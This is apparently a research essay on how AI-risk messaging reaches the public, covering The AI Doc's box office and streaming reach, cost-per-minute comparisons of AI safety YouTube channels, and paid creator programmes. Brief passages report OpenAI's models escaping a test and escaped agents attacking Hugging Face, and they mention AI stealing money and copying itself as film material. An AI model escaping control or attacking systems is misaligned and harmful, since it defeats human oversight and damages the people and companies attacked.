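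Precise details can also backfire. In an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues on cuts to science funding, the detail of a 14-month wait to see a specialist helped people imagine the consequences but also gave them a specific claim to reject. A film that shows exactly how an AI steals money, copies itself and builds a weapon gives sceptics three such claims, but leaving the steps out makes the AI look like magic. Writers could take some of the steps from real incidents, such as when OpenAI's models escaped from a test, so that doubtful viewers can look them up.

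## A documentary about AI in cinemas

Documentary makers can film the people who build AI and the people who fear it, so they don't need to invent a machine. Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell interviewed more than 30 of these people for *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which Focus Features released in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Roher had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, a documentary about the Russian opposition leader, and two of the producers had won Oscars for *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. These awards gave the film a better chance than most of reaching people outside the usual audience for AI risk.

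### A father-to-be asks the questions

Focus Features presented the film as the story of a father-to-be trying to understand the world his child will inherit. Roher's partner, Caroline Lindy, is pregnant, and he is anxious. Viewers can follow this story without knowing anything about AI. According to ScreenAnarchy's *The AI Doc*, Roher begins by asking experts to define AI in the simplest terms, which they find surprisingly hard. Handmade animation breaks up the interviews. In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about children did well and those about extinction did worst. Because Roher's story is about his child's future, he can move from children to extinction without changing the subject.

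People who expect disaster speak first, and *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) describes how they convince Roher that humanity is heading for misery, if not extinction. Lindy then says she needs him to find hope, and he turns to the optimists. *Sundance Documentary 'The AI Doc'* (Moore, 2026) lists a cast that includes the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction. Elon Musk agreed to take part but never turned up.

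One article in Johanna's experiment also moved from fear to hope, and it still raised support for a federal regulator. But its hopeful part described work to reduce the danger, while Roher's optimists mostly promise medical breakthroughs and easier lives. A viewer who has just heard that AI will cure diseases may want it sooner and with fewer rules.

The film closes with suggestions for taking part and a link to its website, where people can join a newsletter by pressing a button that reads "Demand a seat at the table". Signing up is an easier first step than writing to a legislator, but it leaves open what people should demand once they have a say.

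### About 100,000 tickets

The Numbers' *The AI Doc* lists 786 cinemas, an opening weekend of $646,020 and a US total of $1,271,825 after two weeks. How many tickets that total represents depends on the average price. OPB's *Hollywood's summer box office is glowing* (2026) gives $12.87 for a standard ticket this year, while Fortune (2026) reports an average of $10.83 at the American chain Cinemark in the second quarter.

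| | At $12.87 a ticket | At $10.83 a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets, opening weekend | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Tickets per cinema, opening weekend | 64 | 76 |
| Tickets, whole run | 99,000 | 117,000 |

The higher ticket total may be more accurate, since about a tenth of the money came from two Tuesdays, when many American cinemas sell cheaper tickets. Either way, only about one American in 3,000 saw the film in a cinema. *An Inconvenient Truth* sold at least 30 times as many tickets. On 9 April, the last day listed, *The AI Doc* took $26 per cinema, the price of about two tickets. Five days later, people could watch it at home.

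Nobody seems to have published the age, politics or prior interest of the people who bought those tickets, though film companies can collect some of this. *Melania*, a documentary about the president's wife, had opened two months earlier to about $7 million. Vimooz's *Melania Documentary Surpasses Expectations* (2026) reports that 72% of its ticket buyers were women and about 83% were over 45. Michigan Public (2026) quotes an analyst who thought the audience matched President Trump's supporters. Those viewers gave the film an A in an exit poll, as one would expect from people who had paid to see someone they admired.

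General surveys of cinema-going give a rough idea of whom any cinema release will miss. In *As the Academy Awards approach, a look at moviegoing habits*, DeSilver and Jackson (2026) report that 53% of US adults had seen a film in a cinema in the past year. In the Pew Research Center data they use, the share was 64% among people with upper incomes and 43% among people with lower incomes. In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll, poorer Americans were also the most likely to say they knew hardly anything about AI. A cinema release is therefore a poor way to reach them, whatever the film is about.

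### Why a trailer view is not a ticket

The trailer had about 5.8 million views on YouTube, which is 50 to 60 times the number of tickets. A ticket usually means that one person chose the film, paid for it and sat through most of its 104 minutes. A trailer view may be a repeat view by the same person or come from an advertisement before a different video, and the viewer may not have watched to the end.

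The gap nearly disappears when measured in viewing time. If every view had lasted the trailer's full 2 minutes 21 seconds, the total would be about 13.6 million minutes. The cinema audience watched the film for a total of 10 to 12 million minutes. Many people stop watching trailers partway through, so the film probably accounted for more viewing time than the trailer.

Still, the trailer may have reached more people who were new to the subject, because they didn't have to seek it out. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, five headlines raised people's rating of existential risk, so a two-minute trailer of worried experts could also have some effect, at least for a while. But few of these viewers went to see the film. Even if every ticket buyer had watched the trailer exactly once, only about one view in 50 would have led to a ticket.

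### Streaming and screenings

The film was on the streaming service Peacock for about four months, then moved to Netflix in the United States on 15 September for a ten-month run. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit whose co-founders appear in the film, announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently. That figure refers to people with access to the film rather than people who watched it, and a reader in Australia complained under the announcement of being unable to find it anywhere.

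Netflix's published rankings give only an upper limit on the first week's audience. The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026) reproduces the global list for 14 to 20 September, and *The AI Doc* is not among the ten English-language films. *Shrek*, in tenth place, had 2.2 million views. Netflix calculates views by dividing the total hours watched by the film's length, so ten people who each stopped watching *The AI Doc* after about ten minutes would count as one view. The film was available for only six days that week, and it may have done respectably without making a worldwide list. A twentieth of *Shrek*'s views would have matched the audience for *The AI Doc*'s whole cinema run.

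Netflix's most popular documentaries draw far more people, but they are on other subjects, such as true crime. What's on Netflix's *Most Watched Documentaries on Netflix in 2026 So Far* (2026) ranks a film about the kidnapping of Elizabeth Smart third, with 35.5 million views, and one about the abuser Jodi Hildebrandt fourth, with 29.4 million.

Netflix has since tried telling an AI story in much the same way. On 12 October it released *AI Gone Wild*, a 27-minute documentary about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. In *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack*, Pozirekides (2026) introduces the film by describing hundreds of intruders and possible felonies, and Netflix's blurb reads, "Did AI just commit a felony?" Someone who would never choose a film about the future of AI might choose this one, and the same incident had already worked well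 in the Engagious focus groups. If Netflix published comparable figures for the two films, advocates would learn something about how much the presentation matters.

Community screenings are another way to get around selective exposure, because people may come for the company or the venue. SLUG Magazine's *The AI Doc* (2026) advertised one in Salt Lake City. The Center for Humane Technology asked supporters to host their own and to share the film with five people. A commenter, Sister Rose Pacatte, described hearing speakers discuss the film at a Vatican-sponsored event in Rome. An invitation from a church or a neighbour could reach people whom a trailer wouldn't persuade. But there seems to be no public count of screenings or attendance, and someone who organises a screening through an AI newsletter may mostly invite friends who also read it.

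### Sign-ups

The only figure for what people did after the film comes from Slashdot's *Hundreds of Theatres Show Apocalyptic-Yet-Optimistic New Movie, 'The AI Doc'*, which reported 6,948 newsletter sign-ups around 5 April. By then the film had sold roughly 91,000 to 109,000 tickets, or about one sign-up for every 13 to 16 tickets. That rate is much higher than the roughly one in 500 viewers who bought a carbon offset after Al Gore's film, but the newsletter was free, while an offset cost about $100.

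Not everyone who signed up had bought a ticket. Some may have seen the film at a festival, watched only the trailer or followed a link from an article. People who were already interested in AI are also the most likely to want a newsletter about it. The website's operators could have added one question to the form to find out how many were new to the subject.

Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a web page for people who have seen the film, offers viewers who want to do more a discussion guide, a report with seven principles for AI policy and design, and a link to a campaign called the Human Movement. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Tristan Harris, one of the center's co-founders, says he wants a mass audience because he thinks the race between companies and countries will change once people fear everybody losing more than they fear losing to a rival. The people who most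 need to feel that fear run the companies and governments in the race, and several of the company leaders appear in the film. To influence them, the public would have to turn its fear into votes, laws or lost customers, which a count of newsletter subscribers doesn't measure.

### What the critics disagreed about

On Rotten Tomatoes, 89% of 53 critics and 87% of viewers with verified tickets reviewed *The AI Doc* positively. The site summed up the reviews by describing the film as balanced and humane, and Variety's reviewer found it "playful and heady". ScreenAnarchy's reviewer thought that showing both sides could look noncommittal but was an honest response to an uncertain future.

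Critics who disliked the film disagreed about whether it was too simple or too crowded. The New York Times critic found parts fascinating but thought Roher and Tyrell had covered so much that they confused more than they clarified. The Los Angeles Times critic called it an "aggravating soup of information and opinion" and complained that it treated the audience like children by presenting the doomers first, then the cheerleaders, and only then the real complications. But a viewer who has never heard any of these arguments may need to meet them one at a time, even if the reviewer presumably didn't.

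The more serious complaint is that Roher let extreme forecasts pass with little challenge. Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of claims about AI, gave him an interview because she thought he wanted to help his audience make sense of the debate. She and Decca Muldowney call the result "hype of the doomer-booster variety", seen through a naive lens. On this view, putting people who predict extinction next to people who predict miracles doesn't balance the film, because both groups assume that AI will become enormously powerful. Bender, who doubted that assumption on camera, disagrees with both groups.

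Bender is right that a film can interview people on two sides and still leave out a third position. But several capabilities that sounded like hype in January are harder to dismiss after a year in which AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a company. The forecasts of extinction remain much less certain, and newcomers deserve to hear why informed people reject them. The Harvard event suggests that including these objections needn't weaken the message if someone answers them.

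Other critics thought Roher was too gentle with the company heads. Chuck Bowen, in a review collected by Rotten Tomatoes, wrote that the film made no case for trusting people who grow more powerful daily. A viewer quoted by Slashdot objected that it opens with a line about people who don't expect their children to reach high school and ends by putting the burden on the audience. The viewer's complaint is about fairness, but the ending also has a practical problem, because anyone who accepts the opening line will find a newsletter far too small a response. Mashable's reviewer compared the film to a panic attack but expected viewers to leave feeling less helpless.

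### Newcomers or the already curious

The cinema audience was probably mostly people who were already curious about AI. They paid to see a film with "AI" and a pun on "apocalypse" in its title, and there were too few of them to suggest that the film had reached many others. Newcomers are more likely to have come across the trailer, the Netflix page or a local screening. One Slashdot commenter recommended the film for "non tech industry associates and relatives", which is how Massimog had hoped worried people would use a comic. If enough people did this, later viewers could be quite different from the cinema audience.

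Joanne Kiefer, a viewer who commented on Rotten Tomatoes, found the film boring and was "pretty sure there is nothing to fear about AI". Her comment is evidence that the film reached at least one person who wasn't already worried, though it doesn't seem to have changed her mind.

Netflix could answer much of the question about reach without a survey, because it knows what its subscribers watched before *The AI Doc*. If most people who finished the film had already seen other documentaries about technology, it mainly reached the existing audience for such films. Cinemas could have given people a short form on their way in, asking how much they had heard about AI and, as the Existential Risk Observatory does, which events they thought most likely to cause human extinction.

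Measuring persuasion is harder, partly because the news kept changing. Roher told Democracy Now! on 8 October that he was "really scared", and a run of AI-driven hacks had alarmed researchers since the film came out. A before-and-after study of Netflix viewers that autumn would therefore have been of little use.

Netflix could instead promote the film to a randomly chosen half of its subscribers, but the effect would be very hard to detect. Suppose the promotion led an extra 3% of that half to watch, and 10% of those viewers became very concerned about AI as a result. The share of the whole half who were very concerned would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, and researchers would need to survey more than 400,000 people in each half to detect that reliably.

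It would be much cheaper to recruit 2,000 people who had heard little about AI and had no plans to see the film, pay a random half to watch it while the others watched the documentary about Elizabeth Smart, and question them all a month later.

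## YouTube channels and the cost of viewing time

Netflix has not published how long people watched *The AI Doc*, but YouTube shows every creator how many minutes people spent on each video and how they found it. Anyone who also knows what a video cost can calculate the cost per minute watched and compare channels. The figures don't measure what viewers already knew about AI risk or whether they changed their minds.

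### Four channels about AI risk

Robert Miles has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. In *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, Pour called Miles's channel the most popular video series on alignment in 2024, when it had 145,000 subscribers. The channel goes into more technical detail than most, and many of its viewers first saw Miles on Computerphile, a channel for people who like computer science.

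Rational Animations tells stories and explains arguments in cartoons. Its makers describe themselves as about 40 "artists, writers, and tech dorks," according to vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025). The channel had 351,000 subscribers in April 2025. OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* now lists 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views.

The channel Species, run by Drew Spartz, covers worst-case scenarios in videos of about 18 minutes, such as *The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War*. Social Discovery's *Species* describes the videos as biweekly, but its own count works out to one every 28 days.

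AI in Context, the newest of the four, belongs to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and now concentrates on AI. Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd announced it in July 2025 in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, after a decade of what they called "extremely lengthy podcasts". Floyd presents its long, cinematic documentaries. The first dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humans lose control of AI progress within a few years, and has passed 10 million views. The second was about the day Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports over three million views for it.

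### A price for a minute of attention

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare channels like these by what they achieved per dollar. They had in mind GiveWell's comparisons of global health charities, and started with YouTube because its figures were the easiest to get. Their basic unit was the viewer minute, which is one person watching one minute of video.

viewer minutes = views × length × share watched

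score = viewer minutes × audience × fidelity × message ÷ cost

Some creators sent their actual viewing figures. For the others, Abramovitch and Chen assumed the average viewer watched 33% of a video. They counted unpaid work as a cost, valued at roughly what the creator could have earned, and subtracted advertising and sponsorship income. The other three factors are judgements.

| Factor | What it measures | Scale |
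|---|---|---|
| Audience | How much the viewers could influence the world | 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and usually between 1 and 10 |
| Fidelity | How well the video gets an important idea across, compared with an average Robert Miles video | 1 if equal to Miles, 0.5 if two minutes are worth one of Miles's |
| Message | How close the message is to the one the person doing the sum most wants to spread | 1 for exactly that message, −1 for its opposite |

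For example, if a donor most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, they would give a message score of 0.5 to a video calling for a pause. The audience factor has almost no upper limit, and Abramovitch suggested a value of a billion for a video watched only by the US president.

Miles's channel had about 31.6 million viewer minutes on the 33% assumption. Abramovitch put its cost at $100,000 a year for ten years, which works out to about 32 minutes per dollar. Fidelity is set at 1 because Miles is the standard of comparison. Abramovitch gave the audience a weight of 12, which raises the score before the message factor to about 380, compared with 32 for a weight of 1.

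Abramovitch estimated that a dollar spent on YouTube advertising buys about 8 viewer minutes, at three cents for 15 seconds. A Super Bowl commercial costs about the same per viewer minute. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. Even unweighted, Miles's videos seem to cost about a quarter as much per viewer minute as advertising. One commenter doubted that advertisements reach equally good viewers, since those viewers haven't chosen to watch. But reaching people who haven't chosen to watch is the attraction of advertising for an advocate trying to get past selective exposure, provided that 15 seconds is long enough to tell them anything.

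Miles then turned up in the comments with better numbers.

| Version of the sum | Viewer minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | With an audience weight of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 380 |
| Miles's actual viewing time | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 560 |
| Counting only the grants Miles received | 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 | 1,900 |
| Adding Miles's Computerphile videos | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,700 |

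The last row makes Miles look more cost-effective than he was, because it includes Computerphile's viewers but not its costs. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include earnings Miles had given up, which is fair, since he could have taken a well-paid job instead. The unweighted figure could be anywhere from 32 to several hundred, depending on what counts as Miles's work and what counts as its cost. Abramovitch and Chen said they were more confident in their ranking than in the value of a single weighted minute, but errors this large could easily change the ranking too.

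Subtracting income from costs also produces odd scores. *Cognitive Revolution*, an interview podcast, had costs of about $750,000 and income of $500,000, so the calculation used $250,000 and its score tripled. A podcast that broke even would have a net cost of zero and an infinite score. Abramovitch acknowledged that sponsorship income "somewhat breaks" the formulas.

### One hit against ten years of work

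The first AI in Context documentary cost about $126,000, including $75,000 of staff time. Most creators spent far less on a video, and Chen had expected cheap, quick videos to do better. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, later put the cost nearer $160,000 and reported about 1.4 million hours of viewing. That is about 525 minutes of viewing per dollar, before any weighting. The second documentary cost slightly more and got about 145 minutes per dollar.

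Rational Animations had spent a total of about $4.4 million, which Abramovitch said was more than all the other channels on the list combined. It ranked eighth with or without the quality weights. One reader calculated that it had received about 5 views per dollar, compared with 36 for AI in Context.

This comparison is unfair to Rational Animations. Its total covers years of videos, including those that few people watched, whereas AI in Context had released only one major video, which was a hit. Messinger's team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. With 50,000 views and the same average watch time of nine minutes, the video would have produced about 3 viewing minutes per dollar, well below advertising. A donor choosing what to fund next doesn't know whether a video will be a hit. Messinger warned that the second video would probably do less well, and it did, though it still beat the advertising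 benchmark many times over.

The list also left out channels that had started and failed, as another commenter noted. The host of *Doom Debates*, which came near the bottom, complained that a calculation done in a show's first year makes it look too wasteful, because a new show spends money early and finds most of its audience later. Abramovitch refused to include forecasts because every creator would predict a lot of growth. That seems right for a published ranking, but a donor backing a new channel is paying for its future audience and has to make some forecast.

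Views that creators pay for cause more trouble. Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews, documentaries and short clips about AI safety, pointed out that some podcasts on the list had bought many of their views through advertising. Suppose a podcaster pays three cents for a view of an hour-long interview. When the real viewing time was unknown, the formula counted a third of the interview, or 20 minutes, which comes to 667 minutes per dollar. The advertising benchmark was based on a three-cent view lasting 15 seconds, which comes to only 8 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch replied that the cost already includes money spent on promotion, but that doesn't correct the error in the minutes. Viewers watched 29% and 35% of the two AI in Context documentaries, close to the assumed 33%, but only 12% of Trazzi's most-viewed podcasts.

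### Eighteen minutes per dollar or 389

Trazzi also disputed the score for his TikTok clips, many of them cut from other people's interviews. Abramovitch and Chen listed 18 minutes per dollar, and Trazzi's corrected figure was 389. He called both numbers quality-adjusted, but they seem to be plain viewer minutes divided by cost.

| Whose figure | Viewer minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
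| Abramovitch and Chen | About 430,000 | $24,000 | 18 |
| Trazzi, counting four weeks paid for by a grant | About 3.1 million | $8,000 | 389 |
| Trazzi, counting 13 weeks including unpaid work | 4.15 million | $26,000 | 160 |

Most of the gap arose because Abramovitch underestimated viewing time by a factor of about ten, having asked for the viewing time but received only a view count to estimate it from. Abramovitch had the better argument on cost. If unpaid weeks counted as costing nothing, any creator could improve their score by not drawing a salary for a while, which nobody can keep up. Trazzi accepted the $26,000 cost, which makes 160 the best of the three figures.

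They still disagreed about what those minutes were worth. Abramovitch had multiplied them by about 0.1, arguing that podcast clips convey a message poorly and that short videos have a much less valuable audience. Trazzi thought the multiplier should be about 1, after halving an earlier fidelity score that another commenter found implausibly high for people scrolling through a feed. For the same minutes and cost, the clips score 16 with Abramovitch's multiplier and 160 with Trazzi's.

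In Trazzi's data, 88% of the people who watched the clips were over 25, 61% were over 35, and a third were in the United States. Older Americans are more likely than younger ones to have heard little about AI, so TikTok may be a better way to reach newcomers than its reputation suggests. Trazzi's most popular clip got 1.4 million views. About 15% of viewers watched it to the end, and 11,000 people began following the account.

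### Minutes or emails

Several readers objected to counting minutes at all. The first minute a newcomer spends on AI risk probably matters more than the hundredth. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, even though the hour-long video would get 240 million viewer minutes and the introduction only 200 million. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice but would prefer the hour-long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. This implies that Abramovitch values a minute of the long video roughly 60% as much as a minute of the short one.

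In defense of longer videos, Spartz noted that sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video, and took this as a sign that makers of short clips have little influence over their audiences. But a 30-second clip is a twentieth as long as a ten-minute video, so the price per minute may be about the same. Sponsors also want people who will buy something today, whereas an advocate may be content if someone hears of the problem for the first time.

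Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that if the aim is to get people to act, the calculation should count actions. The main example is a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that was entirely about how to email a representative in 17 seconds. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with the same campaign group, ControlAI, had 1.4 million views but produced far fewer emails, less than one for every 700 views.

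Trazzi attributes the difference to the first video's relentless requests. That is probably part of the reason, since a request that takes up a whole video is hard to miss. But the viewers may also have differed. People who click on a video about how to stop AI from killing them are already at least curious, and some may have been looking for something to do. The cartoon could have reached many more people who were hearing the argument for the first time and were far from ready to write to anyone.

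Trazzi's alternative formula replaces minutes with views, and multiplies them by the share of viewers who act:

weighted actions = views × audience × fidelity × message × actions per view

Views times actions per view is the number of actions, so this formula counts emails and applies the old weights to them. The fidelity weight makes little sense here. If 2,000 people sent the email, the video clearly got its request across, even if it explained instrumental convergence badly. The formula also gives zero to any video that makes no request. Trazzi saw this problem and called the approach a bit short-sighted, because a career change can take years and can begin with a video that asked for nothing.

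Trazzi's own solution is to treat videos as stages. Short clips introduce people to the subject, videos like the one by Siliconversations get them to act, and technical podcasts inform people who already work on it. Trazzi would then compare creators only with others at the same stage, and give extra credit for work at a neglected stage and for original stories such as *Writing Doom*. Another commenter suggested that a clip could lead viewers to the next stage even if they never decide to learn more, because watching one makes the algorithm more likely to recommend others. Nobody in the discussion had data on how often that happens.

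Counting emails doesn't measure what people understood. Martin Percy, who directs interactive films, objected that YouTube measures exposure, as an advertising business needs to, but not whether viewers learned anything. Participants in his own video workshop are asked at the start and the end how important the AI revolution is, and the share who compare it to the evolution of humans rises from about 10% to 40%. Percy was evaluating his own workshop, and there is an obvious risk that participants gave the answer they thought was wanted.

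The Existential Risk Observatory multiplied its media audience by the share of people who changed their minds in its surveys, and estimated that it had persuaded about 1.8 million people. However, random drift could register as a change of mind in those surveys, and Otto acknowledged that the audience estimates, based mostly on newspaper circulation, may be too high.

Abramovitch answered most of these complaints by saying that minutes are an imperfect proxy for engagement and that this was a first attempt. Abramovitch argued that people seldom act after a one-minute video and are more likely to after a long podcast or a book, so time spent is at least a clue. Readers could also copy the spreadsheet and enter their own weights. That is a good answer to complaints about the weights, but changing them can't make up for the lack of data on what viewers learned.

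### Whose attention counts

Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a high weight after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety partly because of his videos. Four of the 50 were acquaintances who worked in the field, and the rest were mostly people Abramovitch met over three days at two San Francisco social venues popular with people interested in AI. Abramovitch acknowledged that this skewed the answers towards that city and field.

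Three careers are real results, and most channels have none to show. But asking people near the field whom they watch will favour channels with that audience. Trazzi thought Miles also had a head start as the earliest YouTuber on the subject. Abramovitch openly wanted such viewers, and said the aim was to attract a poor computer science student at MIT more than a property developer in Miami.

For an advocate who wants voters, the developer may be more valuable to reach than the student. The student has a good chance of hearing about AI risk anyway, from classmates if not from YouTube, and voters in Miami also elect a member of Congress. The formula has no factor for whether a viewer was already reached. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and Rational Animations' audience a weight of 4. If, to use invented shares, 20% of Miles's viewers and 60% of Rational Animations' viewers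 were new to AI risk, counting only the newcomers would reduce both weights to 2.4 and eliminate Miles's advantage in audience.

Creators could roughly estimate those shares. YouTube reports how many views come from a channel's subscribers, and one commenter suggested counting those for less. The commenter also suggested comparing a video's views with the channel's usual number, which requires only public data. If a channel usually gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, the extra 90,000 are probably mostly from people new to the channel. Those people may already follow the subject, though. From talking to viewers, Trazzi has the impression that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels. If so, the four channels' audiences add up to far fewer people than their view counts suggest.

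80,000 Hours has judged its own advertising by a similar standard. From the start of 2023 to mid-2025, it spent $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships, and its marketing reached hundreds of millions of people. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that it then cut this spending because it was not attracting "particularly promising users" cheaply enough. That decision is sensible for an organisation that wants to fill jobs in AI safety, but it doesn't show whether the ads changed what ordinary voters thought, which 80,000 Hours wasn't trying to find out.

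### How viewers found AI in Context

Messinger provides the best public data on where an audience came from. 80,000 Hours announced the first documentary to about 500,000 newsletter subscribers, so many of the earliest viewers already knew the organisation. Most of the nearly nine million views came later and from within YouTube. Links from other sites brought in only 4% of the first documentary's traffic and 1.1% of the second's. The science presenter Hank Green urged followers to watch the second one twice, but Messinger saw no clear rise in views afterwards.

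The share of people who clicked on the first documentary when YouTube offered it rose over time. Messinger takes this to mean that strangers liked it even more than the newsletter's readers did. It could also mean that the algorithm got better at finding people who like videos about AI, which would be selective exposure. The comments suggest that at least some viewers came from outside that group, since some commenters complained of fear-mongering or insisted that language models are mere "prediction tools".

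The subject probably helped more than the channel did. A BBC video about *AI 2027* also did unusually well, and one by another YouTuber got about eight times that creator's average. Messinger thinks people kept watching because it was a story.

About one view in 45 led to a new subscription. Messinger had no other good data on who was watching or whether they behaved differently afterwards. He guessed that an hour of video was worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Each hour people spent watching the first documentary cost 11 cents, so the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. That range is too wide to use in choosing between a video and an article.

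The team also wasn't sure what it wanted viewers to do. For its third documentary, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it made a web page with more background, ways to build skills and a list of opportunities. One commenter asked for suggestions for people who won't work in AI safety, such as where to donate or how to meet others. Nearly all of the channel's millions of viewers are in that position. Another commenter admired the documentary but thought it too technical for a general audience, and asked whether anyone had tested it on one.

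## Paying established creators to cover AI risk

A new channel may never find an audience, so some advocates pay people who already have one. ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs British lawmakers, has tried both. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in April 2026, reports that ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode of Hank Green's science series *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

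The comparison makes sponsorship look a little too good, since a campaign group may put little work into its own channel. AI in Context's first documentary was a hit, but its makers hadn't expected that, whereas a sponsor can look up how many people usually watch *SciShow*. However, the audience stays with the creator, so to reach the same viewers again, ControlAI has to pay for another video or persuade them to sign up. ControlAI also seems not to have published what either video cost, so outsiders can't work out the cost per viewer minute.

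ControlAI reports 14 videos with creators in 2025, on channels with more than 20 million subscribers in total. That total overstates the reach, because some people subscribe to several of the channels and most subscribers miss any given video. The group also reports that more than 30,000 people sent over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, or about five per person. Some of the messages probably came from the videos, but others may have come from ControlAI's advertisements.

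### Fellowships and grants

Other funders train or support creators and let them choose their own subjects within limits. The best-known programme is the Frame Fellowship in San Francisco, co-founded by Austin Chen, who had helped rank AI safety channels by cost. Mox, which advertised an early version, called it "an opportunity for attention arbitrage" because each dollar spent on AI safety videos bought about 120 viewer minutes. New creators will probably do worse, since such calculations rarely include channels that failed early.

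The first group of 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, spent eight weeks there from January to March 2026. *The Frame Fellowship*, the original call for applicants, offered flights, housing, meals and a stipend. In return, fellows had to devote 60% of their posts to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, by Chen's co-founder, reports more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows got funding or contracts from groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. That is a good result for a training programme, but it doesn't show who watched the content.

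The 60% rule also undermines the reason for recruiting someone with a following, because a person who follows an account for romance novels may leave if most of its content becomes about AI. Tyler Alterman, who took part in a different programme, similarly said that the singer Ariana Grande would alienate many of her fans if she suddenly turned to AI safety.

Frame's second group of 14 fellows ran for ten weeks from September to November. *Meet the Fellows* introduces the group, including a former CNBC correspondent, an investigative journalist and the founder of EO, a media company that is influential in Korea and has over a million subscribers. Six of the 14 were due to work with outside organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and the Midas Project, which campaigns to hold AI companies accountable. One planned to use the time to recruit safety researchers. Frame does not seem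 to have published results for this group yet.

The Future of Life Institute gives grants to creators through a media accelerator it launched in 2025. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. According to the institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*, it is looking for people who already have a following, preferably those who will cover AI regularly. In September the institute gave priority to videos about companies racing to replace workers, harmful incidents and loss of control. It also warned that decisions would take longer.

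Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long camp in Berkeley in July 2026, gave creators the most freedom over their subjects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid for part of it. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, nearly 60 creators lived there free as long as they posted a short video every day, on any subject. The organisers hoped that some would come to care about AI risk and tell their followers about it unprompted.

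### Whether the viewers are different

Advocates mostly approach science educators and people who already post about AI, such as the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who posts tips on TikTok about using AI. A sponsored *SciShow* episode does reach beyond the usual audience, since most of the show's viewers have probably never read LessWrong. But these viewers choose to learn about science in their spare time and may well hear about AI risk somewhere else. The Americans who have heard least about AI are more often older, poorer or not using it at all, and a science channel is probably not a good way to reach them.

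Janet Oganah, one of the first Frame fellows, has a different audience. She was born in Kenya, has lived mostly in London, and posts on TikTok as JatGPT, usually about AI and work. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her audience are women and that it includes people in East Africa, Britain, the United States and the African diaspora. Her followers come for advice about jobs, the theme that did best in the Seismic Foundation's message test, so she can raise other risks without changing the subject much. But her figures don't show how many followers had already heard of AI risk.

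Avalon Warren, who went to the Berkeley camp, has more than 1.3 million followers on Instagram and TikTok and used to post mostly about hair, makeup and fashion. In July she posted about the escape of OpenAI's models and the attack on Hugging Face. Most people in the Engagious focus groups had not heard of that incident, and her followers may not have either. The post is close to what the organisers wanted, but one post doesn't show that she will keep covering the subject or that her followers want her to.

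The camp's biggest success about AI was Avisha NessAiver's TikTok correcting false claims about how much water data centres use, which got more than 6 million views. It shows that a careful video about AI can spread widely, but it told viewers that one common worry was exaggerated rather than warning them about AI risk.

Campaigners have also started projects for groups that science channels are likely to miss. Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* describes a grant programme of up to $5 million, with projects for trade unions, parents and religious communities. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced Protect What's Human, a campaign that could spend up to $8 million and began in five states, some largely rural.

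| Intended audience | Documented effort | Public data on who was reached |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers | Science videos by a Chilean law student at the Berkeley camp | Nearly 100,000 followers, with no breakdown |
| Korean speakers | Interviews with AI safety researchers by EO's founder | None found |
| Religious communities | Teaching materials with the group AI and Faith, and a project for engaged Buddhists | None found |
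| Union members | Work with unions in Germany and Greece | None found |
| Parents, workers and veterans | Films by a Frame fellow with the group Humans in Control | None found |
| Rural Americans | Protect What's Human in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina | None found |
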